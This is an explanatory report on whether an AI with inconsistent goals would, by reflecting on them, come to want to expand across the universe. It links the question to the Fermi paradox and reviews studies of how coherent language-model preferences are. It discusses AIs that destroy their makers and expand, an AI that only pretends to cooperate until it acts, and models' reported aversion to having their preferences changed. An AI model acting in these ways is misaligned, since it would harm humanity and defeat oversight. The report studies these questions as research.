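# Would an AI with inconsistent goals come to want the whole universe once it reflected on them?

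## What is being asked, and what does it have to do with the absence of visible aliens?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could have arisen and the lack of any sign that it has. One proposed solution is that civilisations eventually build AI that destroys them before they spread. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* presents this idea to a general audience. It describes AI in military systems as a particular danger and settling other planets early as a precaution.

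The usual reply is that an AI that wipes out its makers would still exist afterwards. If it went on to use the planets and stars around it, astronomers should see what the AI built instead of what the aliens built, so the empty sky would be as puzzling as before. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, an online essay, concludes that AI is "certainly not a great filter" because an AI "would likely expand through the universe itself". This certain conclusion rests on an expansion that the essay calls only likely, and whether an AI would expand depends on what it wants.

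Present training methods could leave an AI with motives that conflict, or that switch on and off with the situation, with no single clear aim behind them. The question is whether such an AI, once it was powerful and free to think over its motives, would come to want the whole universe or would settle for something small and nearby.

### The visibility objection

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxies, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex and tool-using animals. Nothing we can see seems to have completed the ninth step, so at least one of the nine must be very improbable. Hanson called the combined difficulty of these steps the Great Filter. The absence of visible aliens is a threat to humanity only if a hard step lies ahead, because humanity will then probably fail at it too.

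Katja Grace (2010), in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, applied this to AI. An AI that escapes human control and reshapes the reachable universe has passed the filter, because its star has gone from dead matter to visible expansion. If an earlier civilisation had produced such an AI within roughly our past light cone (the region from which light has had time to reach us), we would already see the results, and arguably we don't. So an AI of this sort cannot be what stops civilisations from becoming visible. Grace also argued that the large filter makes a future AI explosion on Earth less likely, and much less likely under the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers share one's situation. The visibility objection does not need that rule. Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* builds on the same opposition between a late filter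 and an unfriendly AI, using models that assume humanity faces at most one of them.

The objection would be weak if expansion took so many resources that only an obsessed agent would attempt it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the resources needed, using technologies that known physics permits. In its scheme, machines dismantle Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors orbiting the Sun. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of collectors powers the mining of the next. Even if each batch takes five years to process, the machines dismantle the planet in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. This uses less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets. The swarm then powers launchers that fire self-copying machines of about 30 grams each, with rockets attached only for braking. In the fusion-rocket version,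 two probes leave for each of some 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light, and launching them all takes six hours of the swarm's energy output.

Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that ten times as much large-grained dust between the galaxies would make it hard to get beyond the local group of galaxies, and that small losses in rocket efficiency would sharply increase the energy needed. If the machines weighed 500 tons each, the upper limit they consider, the same launch would take about 11,400 years of output, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale. Their calculations, run backwards, imply that about 2.6 million galaxies are close enough for probes travelling at half the speed of light to have reached us if they had set out two billion years ago.

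The objection assumes both that expansion would happen and that we would see it, but expansion might not be visible. Armstrong and Sandberg think a civilisation that wanted to stay hidden could colonise the universe discreetly with only slightly more effort. Hanson expects expansion to be visible, because colonists competing for resources would enclose stars or take them apart. An AI with no competitors might have less reason to do so.

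Both works also base much of their case for expansion on the variety of motives within a civilisation. Even if most members prefer to stay at home, a few who don't are enough to start expanding. Armstrong and Sandberg object that the opposing view assumes a "uniformity of motive". Hanson adds that the society must be competitive enough for its members to hold and act on different views. An AI that has replaced its makers may not meet this condition, because it may be one system, or many copies of one system, with no dissenting minority to leave. Expansion would then depend on the motives of very few agents, perhaps only one.

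### Large goals and small ones

This report examines the assumption that the AI's goals are large. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. One can then describe an agent as choosing the action with the highest expected score, which is the sum of each possible outcome's score multiplied by its probability. Reflection is an agent's reasoning about its own motives, which may change them. For example, someone reflects in this sense when she notices that she works weekends for money she never spends, and stops.

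A goal's scope is how much of space, time and the population of possible beings it is about. Keeping one reactor safe is a goal of narrow scope, while preventing suffering wherever it occurs has about the widest scope possible. A goal is satiable if some finite amount of resources satisfies it completely, and open-ended if more resources always serve it better, if only slightly. Scope and satiability vary independently. A farmer who wants as much wheat as possible from one field has a narrow, open-ended goal. An agent that wants a single plaque on every planet in the galaxy has a wide, satiable goal, but would still have to travel to achieve it. The absence of visible aliens therefore depends less on either property alone than on whether the home star's resources are enough to satisfy a goal.

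Motives are incoherent when no single utility function describes them well, which can happen in four quite different ways. Some inconsistency is random variation, as when a customer who likes soup and salad about equally orders soup on Monday and salad on Tuesday for no particular reason. Preferences can also run in a cycle. If a flat-hunter prefers the first flat to the second for its rent, the second to the third for its light, and the third to the first for its location, a broker could charge him for each swap indefinitely, which philosophers call a money pump. Preferences can also have gaps. A student may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, even when the medical salary rises slightly, though that would settle the choice if the two were exactly tied. Finally, choices can depend on context, as with a man who never cooks meat at home but always eats it when his hosts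 serve it.

Reflection would affect these inconsistencies differently. Choices may vary randomly around a stable taste. Breaking a cycle means giving up at least one of the preferences in it, and a gap can close in many ways, so the outcome may depend on chance. The man with two diets may see nothing to correct. A utility function can even describe his choices if the outcomes it scores include whose table he is sitting at. Kokotajlo (2025) notes in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, that the expected-utility model is flexible enough to represent pretty much any behaviour. The word "well" in the definition therefore matters, because a function with a separate clause for every situation may fit everything an agent has done without helping to predict what the agent would do with a galaxy.

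### What training may leave behind

Shard theory predicts that motives depend on context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how people acquire values. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then come more readily in similar situations. The person now has what Pope and Turner call a shard, a motive that influences behaviour only in the kinds of situation that trigger it. *Shard Theory*, a later assessment, retells their other example, a baby who likes juice and learns step by step to grab the pouch, to move around in search of it and to model where it might be. This process doesn't give the child the goal of getting as much juice as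 possible everywhere. Developers often train AI by reinforcement too, so AI systems may acquire shards of their own.

Researchers can check for this in a small trained system. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went for it and sometimes headed for the old corner. The researchers tested whether features of the maze predicted this choice, using about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps along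 the path, as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit of it. The researchers also found eleven channels inside the network that track the cheese, and by changing one activation out of 32,768 they could often send the network to a spot they chose.

The eleven-point gain is good evidence that the network's goal depends on context, but it leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. The rest could be random variation or could depend on features that the researchers left out. Kokotajlo describes a maze experiment of this kind as producing a tidy rule (go to the corner and, once there, get the cheese), but the choices at the fork look messier than that. The network also cannot reflect, so its behaviour shows how a contextual motive can arise in training, but not what would happen to it under reflection.

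For more capable systems, Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways an AI could combine several goals. In a weighted compromise, the AI always cares about all its goals and trades them off, like a person who balances a career and a family against altruism by giving 10% of his income to charity. In an if-else compromise, the AI pursues one goal under some condition and another otherwise. Kokotajlo's example is a company that maximises profit but would turn its staff over to disaster relief if a disaster struck in front of them and people begged for help. A company with a weighted compromise would already be giving part of its profits to relief elsewhere or preparing for a disaster nearby, but this company does neither.

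Kokotajlo and two other forecasters gave probabilities of 80%, 90% and 80% that if-else compromises would feature prominently in the goals of Agent-3, the scenario's fictional AI researcher. For weighted compromises, they gave 40%, 90% and 80%. An AI could have both kinds. The forecasters say they are extremely uncertain.

The difference matters because expansion takes so few resources. An agent with a weighted compromise considers all its goals in every choice. If even one minor goal would gain from distant galaxies, and the launch takes six hours of power away from the other goals, the agent launches. An agent with an if-else compromise may never make the comparison. Kokotajlo describes a person who keeps an activist group and a job separate, and so misses easy chances to help one while busy with the other. An AI that is curious only when someone hands it a research problem could similarly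 pass up the galaxies, even if reaching them took very little. This separation could break down under reflection, because an agent that reviews all its motives together is aware of them all when it decides what to do next.

It is hard to predict what the AI would then decide, because choosing whether to settle other galaxies is very unlike anything in its training. Kokotajlo suggests that an agent's goals may be stable only within some normal range of situations. He compares this to students who share the same everyday values but disagree wildly about trolley problems and infinite ethics, perhaps because of how the teacher framed the question.

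### What a cosmic ambition requires

A cosmic ambition is a settled aim that leads an agent to take and use resources far beyond its home star system. For an AI with contextual or conflicting motives to arrive at one by reflection, all of the following must hold:

1. The AI reflects on its motives, and what it concludes changes what it does.
2. The result is consistent enough to guide action over a long time.
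3. At least one of the resulting goals has wide scope.
4. That goal does not satiate within the home system.
5. No other motive forbids acting on it, such as a scruple about taking what might belong to others or a commitment to stay within limits.

The consistency condition is weaker than it may seem. DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a pseudonymous online essay, argues that agents which maximise one fixed utility function are an unnatural form for intelligence to take, though it labels this low-confidence speculation. A commenter on the essay suggested a middle position, in which agents would tend to resolve the conflicts they care about but would not want to become complete maximisers, because that would go against preferences they already have. Such an agent could still pursue a large project for a million years, just as people with mixed motives have built cathedrals.

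There is also disagreement about how demanding the conditions on scope and satiation are. Under the insatiable-desire argument, an agent with a hundred modest wants and one open-ended want will expand to satisfy the open-ended one. The list also describes only one route to expansion. Training might produce a large goal directly, without any reflection. An agent with small goals might also take over distant star systems to protect itself. Armstrong and Sandberg count this among the likelier motives, since a civilisation with no use for the galaxies could still send out "police probes" to keep rivals from getting there first.

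### How strong a claim each side needs

Suppose that *n* civilisations each produced an AI of this kind, that each AI independently stays local with probability *p*, and that any expansion would be visible. The chance of seeing no expansion is then *pⁿ*. For that chance to be 50%, *p* must equal 0.5 to the power 1/*n*. The last column of the table gives the chance of expansion per AI that would make at least one visible expansion 95% likely.

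| Civilisations with such an AI | Each must stay local with probability | Or each must expand with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.933 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.993 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.3% |

With 100 civilisations, anyone who blames AI for the silence has to hold that no more than about one such AI in 145 expands. The five conditions make this easier to defend, because all of them must hold for an AI to end up with a cosmic ambition, but they help less than one might hope. If each condition had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, about 3% of these AIs would end up with a cosmic ambition, and the chance of silence from 100 of them would be about 4%. To bring that 3% down to one in 145, each condition would need to have no more than about a 37% chance of holding.

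The opposing side has less to prove. It can grant that nearly all such AIs stay at home and still expect us to see one that didn't. This does require enough civilisations to have built AI, because if only one or two did, even a strong tendency to expand could easily have left no trace. But a defender of the AI explanation gains little by arguing that few civilisations built AI, since something earlier in the Great Filter would then explain most of the absence of visible aliens. A civilisation might also produce more than one AI, and if several rival systems survived their makers, each would be another chance for something to leave.

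The table depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs' motives are independent. AIs in different galaxies cannot influence one another, but a common cause could still give them similar motives, just as unrelated animals evolved similar eyes because light behaves the same way everywhere. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some general fact about learning and reflection makes every trained AI settle for local aims, and that without such a fact each AI has a separate 50% chance of doing so. Any one AI then stays local with probability 0.75, far below 0.993. Yet the chance that all 100 stay local is about 50%, and it would be about the same for a million, because there is a 50% chance that the general fact holds for all of them.

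A shared cause could just as well lead every AI to expand into space. The cause might be pressure to remove inconsistencies that leave an AI worse off, or what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a broader one. Armstrong and Sandberg are wary of explanations based on convergence, since the convergence would have to hold for every kind of being and every value those beings might later adopt. The claim here is weaker because it covers only the AIs that civilisations build, which may have more in common than their builders do. Someone who defends it is not bound by the 0.993 figure, but has to name the cause and give a reason to think it works the same way on AIs whose makers had nothing in common.

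## How consistent are the preferences of today's AI systems?

How far reflection could change an AI depends partly on how inconsistent its motives are. Researchers have measured this in large language models, the text-generating systems behind today's AI assistants, and their results seem to conflict. One study found that preferences became more consistent as models became more capable. Another found frequent inconsistencies in even the best models and no clear link between consistency and model size, though most models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering. A third found that models' mistakes became less consistent the longer the models reasoned. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers counted different things as consistent.

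### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and calculated the percentage of the time the model chose each option.

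They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the percentages. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for some wavering. The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a free lunch has 0.4, each with variance 0.5, the distance is 0.6 and the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time. The better such a function predicts the choices, the closer the preferences are to being consistent. The predictions became steadily more accurate as models got larger.

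Cycles also became rarer as models grew larger. Mazeika and colleagues picked triples of outcomes at random and calculated how likely a model's choices were to form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in one triple out of four, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Larger models also chose more decisively, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness, meaning that the model has a ranking for every pair. Theorems on rational preference typically assume both completeness and the absence of cycles.

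Several other tests supported the same conclusion. More capable models came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the chances themselves. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average of the values they gave to individual Democratic candidates winning, weighted by each candidate's estimated chances. Larger models also valued intermediate situations more consistently with the outcomes those situations were likely to lead to. This effect disappeared when the researchers replaced realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

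The results were weaker for open questions, which are closer to ordinary use. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but a large minority of answers still didn't match the utility function.

The forced choice also hides some kinds of inconsistency. When a model may only answer "A" or "B", a gap in its preferences looks like a tie or a weak preference. A model that always picked option A would look indifferent between all outcomes, because swapping the order gives each outcome half the choices. The questions also came in much the same bare format, so they are poorly suited to finding the contextual motives that shard theory predicts.

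One result even suggests that a kind of inconsistency grows with model size. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, discounted the later money hyperbolically, meaning each extra month mattered less the further away it was. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones did. Mazeika and colleagues take it as a sign that models give considerable weight to the long-term future, but economists also know that hyperbolic discounting can make people abandon their plans. Suppose an agent divides the value of money *n* months away by 1 + 0.1*n*. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, yet it prefers $1,080 in 61 months to $1,000 in 60. After 60 months, it will want to switch to the $1,000. Comparing outcomes at a single moment cannot reveal this reversal, which would matter a lot to an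 AI considering a project whose benefits take millions of years to arrive.

Larger models also had more similar utilities, even when the models came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because their training data overlaps. If so, the motives of AI systems on Earth are far from independent, but only because the systems were trained on much of the same human text. AIs built by another species would not have been trained on that text.

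### Does a better option stay better?

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases, because a utility function can fit past choices without predicting new ones. For example, someone who prefers a week in Rome to a new bicycle should not switch to the bicycle if the trip comes with a better hotel.

The researchers took 146 outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better variants of each. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder in which only one property changed, such as the quality of a generator, from poor to excellent. Human reviewers found that 35 ladders needed revision. Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked every ladder by comparing its steps in pairs, searching them for ambiguities, and putting the seven shuffled steps in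 order. The experiment kept the 100 ladders that passed the first two checks and that GPT-5.5 sorted in exactly the intended order.

Each model then chose 20 times between each step and each of the same 30 comparison statements. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve counts as strictly monotone here if it never falls. In an example from Ajayi and colleagues, a curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes. If the fifth value is 48% instead of 65%, the curve fails, because the model now picks the fifth step less often than the fourth.

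A model's score is the percentage of its curves that pass. The table gives the scores of the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning (writing out a chain of thought before answering).

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
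| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved the score of every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Scores showed no clear trend with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 Standard both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 Standard scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more consistent. Distillation also makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

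The average over all 16 combinations of model and setting was 59.5%, which isn't directly comparable with a cycle rate below 1% because strict monotonicity is a very demanding standard. A curve has six places where it could fall, and one fall is enough to fail. If the six were independent, an average of 59.5% would mean that the win rate held or rose about 92% of the time at each step. With 20 trials per point, a single changed answer can produce a fall. A drop from 95% to 90% also doesn't create a cycle, because the model still prefers both versions to the alternative. The win rate has to drop past 50% to create one. Ajayi and colleagues report that win rates tended to be near 0 or 1, so some of the drops may well be complete reversals, but the score counts large and small drops equally. The random triples in the earlier study were also easier, since most of them compared very different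 things, while neighbouring steps of a ladder are nearly the same.

The score can also be too generous. If a model would take any version of the generator over a parking fine, its curve is flat at the top and passes, even though the comparison tested nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its curves were flat, and only 58.0% of them showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. GLM-4.5 Base, which was not trained as an assistant, had the lowest score. It passed only 10.1% of the time, although rising curves fitted its win rates almost perfectly. The researchers scored this model from the probabilities it gave to each answer, so even a tiny dip probably counted as a failure.

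Still, the inconsistency is real. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. So they could tell which generator was better, yet they sometimes chose it less often than the worse one when each was compared with an unrelated alternative. Position on the ladder also helped to predict choices that the researchers had held out, so the models were responding to the improvements, but not reliably enough to keep every step in order.

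Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 43% on religion and 39% on personal freedom. Turning reasoning on helped least in the two weakest categories. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out a preference order the model already has and does little where the training texts disagree. If that also held for longer reflection, an AI might resolve its minor inconsistencies but keep its deepest conflicts. The evidence is thin, though, because the audit left only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

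### Do models fail the same way twice?

Both studies averaged over repeated answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead studied the variation between them, to find out whether an AI that fails is steadily pursuing the wrong goal or acting in ways that serve no goal.

They split a model's error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the target, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. In the simplest case, error = bias² + variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the mistakes are all scatter. Suppose an AI is supposed to set a dial to 10 and tries four times:

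| Settings | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 9.9, 10.1, 9.9, 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, the team used an equivalent formula for probabilities. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included fixing real software and answering questions about science, general knowledge and the model's own attitudes to AI risk. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Hägele and colleagues note in their companion post that these were frontier models in the summer of 2025, almost a year and a half ago. Their developers have since released far more capable ones.

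The clearest result was that, on every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions that took more reasoning or more actions. These questions tend to be harder, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks got larger,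 their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. If so, many AIs might never have goals consistent enough to guide a long project.

The idea goes back to a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the team, published in 2023. Four volunteers listed 60 entities, including animals, famous people, institutions and machine learning models. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, which the instructions explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for the entity's behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis. The entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked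 lower for coherence, and this was true within each of three groups: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models.

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a post by Sohl-Dickstein, reports what he describes as a pilot survey of eleven researchers he knew personally. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. He points out that clever animals may seem less coherent simply because people find it harder to understand what they are doing. A commenter added that this idea of coherence favours simple reactions like those of a thermostat, which look like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of conditions. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and use their intelligence to become more coherent, which would undo the apparent link between greater intelligence and lower coherence.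 He would regard it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence rose together.

### What the critics got right

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. For example, the AI in the last row of the dial table is never off by more than 0.1, but it scores 1, the same as one that swings between 8 and 12. In RobertM's example, an AI has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so it is almost perfect, yet its error-incoherence is almost total. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

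RobertM also disputed the emphasis on size. In most of the experiments, larger models were as consistent as smaller ones or more so. Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein replied that it depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of three settings showed a robust link between greater intelligence and less consistent errors. But those two were the survey and the small networks imitating an algorithm. Results were mixed in the third setting, which used actual language models, so RobertM has the better case about size. The results still support Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

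The result about length holds up better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but suggests that, among attempts at the same question, longer ones may scatter more because of how the questions work, whatever the model. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead plausibly to any of them. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another critique, argues that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

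The team accepted part of the criticism. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and the paper and the post now use the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the haste of the original post but kept its main argument. He argues that if an AI's errors are mostly scatter, any goal it pursues against its training will at least vary between copies and over time. One complaint was that the study ignores AIs that only pretend to cooperate. He answered that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would steadily bring about an outcome nobody intended. That is true once the AI acts on its aims, but before then it could do well on every test and leave hardly any errors to analyse.

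### Why reasoning appears both to help and to hurt

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's answers to related questions fit together, while Hägele and colleagues tested whether repeated answers to one question go wrong in the same way. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that always chooses the fourth version of a generator over some alternative, but always chooses that alternative over the better fifth version, fails the ladder test even though its answers never vary. A model that follows the passing curve given earlier passes the test, but at the middle step it chooses each option half the time, which is as variable as a choice between two options can be.

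When researchers deliberately varied how much models reasoned, more reasoning usually helped in both studies, with an exception in each. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, and the gains in the ladder test ranged from about 2 to 33 percentage points. Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model but Claude Sonnet 4. Their main result is less comparable because it concerns attempts that happened to run long, and models may run long because they are lost.

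Variation between runs is also the easiest kind of inconsistency to remove. Using o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from up to 32 attempts and found that the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias did not change. They warn that averaging is often impractical when actions cannot be undone. But an AI deciding whether to settle other galaxies would have plenty of time to deliberate first, and if it could copy itself, it could consult as many copies as it liked without changing any of its values.

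On open-ended questions about AI risk, the content of a model's answers varied more when its average reasoning was longer. If something similar happens when an AI thinks about its own motives, two copies that start with the same values could end up with different ones. AIs on different worlds would then be even less likely to reach the same conclusion, which makes it harder to argue that none of them would expand beyond its own world. This extrapolates from short answers by 2025 models, and copies that discussed their conclusions with each other might well converge again.

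### Scope and reflection

A perfectly consistent agent could want only a well-kept garden. None of these studies measured the scope of a model's goals, and a model's ranking of one outcome above another doesn't show how much of the preferred outcome would be enough for it.

Mazeika and colleagues came closest to measuring satiation when they asked AI systems about different quantities of the same good. Utility often followed a logarithmic curve very closely, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the quantity and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is positive, each doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility, so the goal is open-ended. Going from one galaxy's worth of a good to 760 million galaxies' worth would add about 30 times as much utility as one doubling. But the curve may not continue beyond the quantities they asked about. For example, a desire that is fully satisfied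 at a million could look logarithmic up to a thousand.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models prefer outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves multiply. The correlation was moderate, and for some models above 50%. Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give them power without coercion, while most of the larger ones strongly disfavoured coercive power. A similar aversion might keep an AI from taking what could belong to others. However, the models were only stating preferences between short descriptions, and the researchers call this part of the work preliminary. The results don't show how many similar AIs a model would want or what it would give up for them.

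The studies are even weaker evidence about sustained reflection, because none of them showed a model its own inconsistent answers and gave it time to revise them. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but the model may deny, when asked directly, that it prefers one country's people to another's. On reflection, it could resolve that conflict by correcting its choices or by giving up the principle that it shouldn't favor one nationality.

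Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to having their stronger preferences reversed. This aversion could make an AI hold on to small, local goals as firmly as to large ones. But the questions described only the reversal, not its cause, and an AI might object to a change that someone else imposes yet accept the same change when its own reasoning leads to it.

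## Does pressure towards consistency make an agent's goals larger?

Many writers on AI safety expect a capable AI to correct itself when it notices its choices clashing with its principles, because inconsistent preferences can make an agent lose things it wants, though the AI might also just carry on. Such losses are the best-studied form of coherence pressure, which is anything that rewards an agent for removing inconsistencies among its preferences. This pressure acts on only some inconsistencies, and a perfectly consistent agent can want very little. These limits matter because the pressure could make nearly all AIs expand if it acted on every AI and consistent goals tended to be large.

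### How a cycle of preferences loses money

The book *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a dean hiring a professor in 1955. A full professorship pays $5,000, an associate professorship $5,500 and an assistant professorship $6,000. The recruit prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige. She starts with the full professorship, and the dean charges $20 per swap.

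| Swap | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Assistant | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant | Associate | $40 |
| 3 | Associate | Full | $60 |

She is back where she began with $60 less, and the dean can start again. The argument assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some small amount to get it.

A recruit who knows the dean's whole plan can avoid paying to end up where she started. She sees that if she took the associate contract, she would then pay to swap it for the full professorship, so the second swap would lead back to her original job minus the fees. She would rather be an assistant professor, so she stops after one swap.

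Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that she loses money because she plans ahead. The dean announces that she can pay $20 now to keep the full professorship for good. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate contract, and if she refuses that too, the assistant contract. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would choose assistant over full. Turning down the associate contract would therefore make her an assistant professor. She would accept it, because she prefers associate to assistant. So refusing to pay the $20 means becoming an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less. She pays the $20 to keep a position she already had. In a longer version, she pays over $1,000,000.

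An AI that has replaced its makers may never meet anyone who exploits its inconsistent preferences, but it could still waste resources by acting on them. For example, it might move a mining plant from one asteroid to a second, then to a third and back to the first, because it prefers each site to the one before, and burn fuel on every move. The strength of the pressure towards consistency depends on how often such situations come up and on whether the AI notices what it is doing.

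### What the axioms require

The standard account of consistent preference comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem has four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
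3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The same holds for any other probability between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it would give up Y for X with some small enough risk of Z, and would not give up Y for Z with some small enough chance of X.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One can work out the function from the agent's choices. The best outcome gets a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a cottage and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the cottage scores 0.7.

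The axioms concern only how preferences fit together. They don't mention losses or restrict what the agent may prefer, and both omissions have led to long disputes.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an agent that departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. But he denies that an AI that follows the theory must pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor twitching perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Similarly, a traveller who pays an airline to fly her to Paris and then pays it to fly her home has not fallen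 for a money pump, because she wanted a week in Paris.

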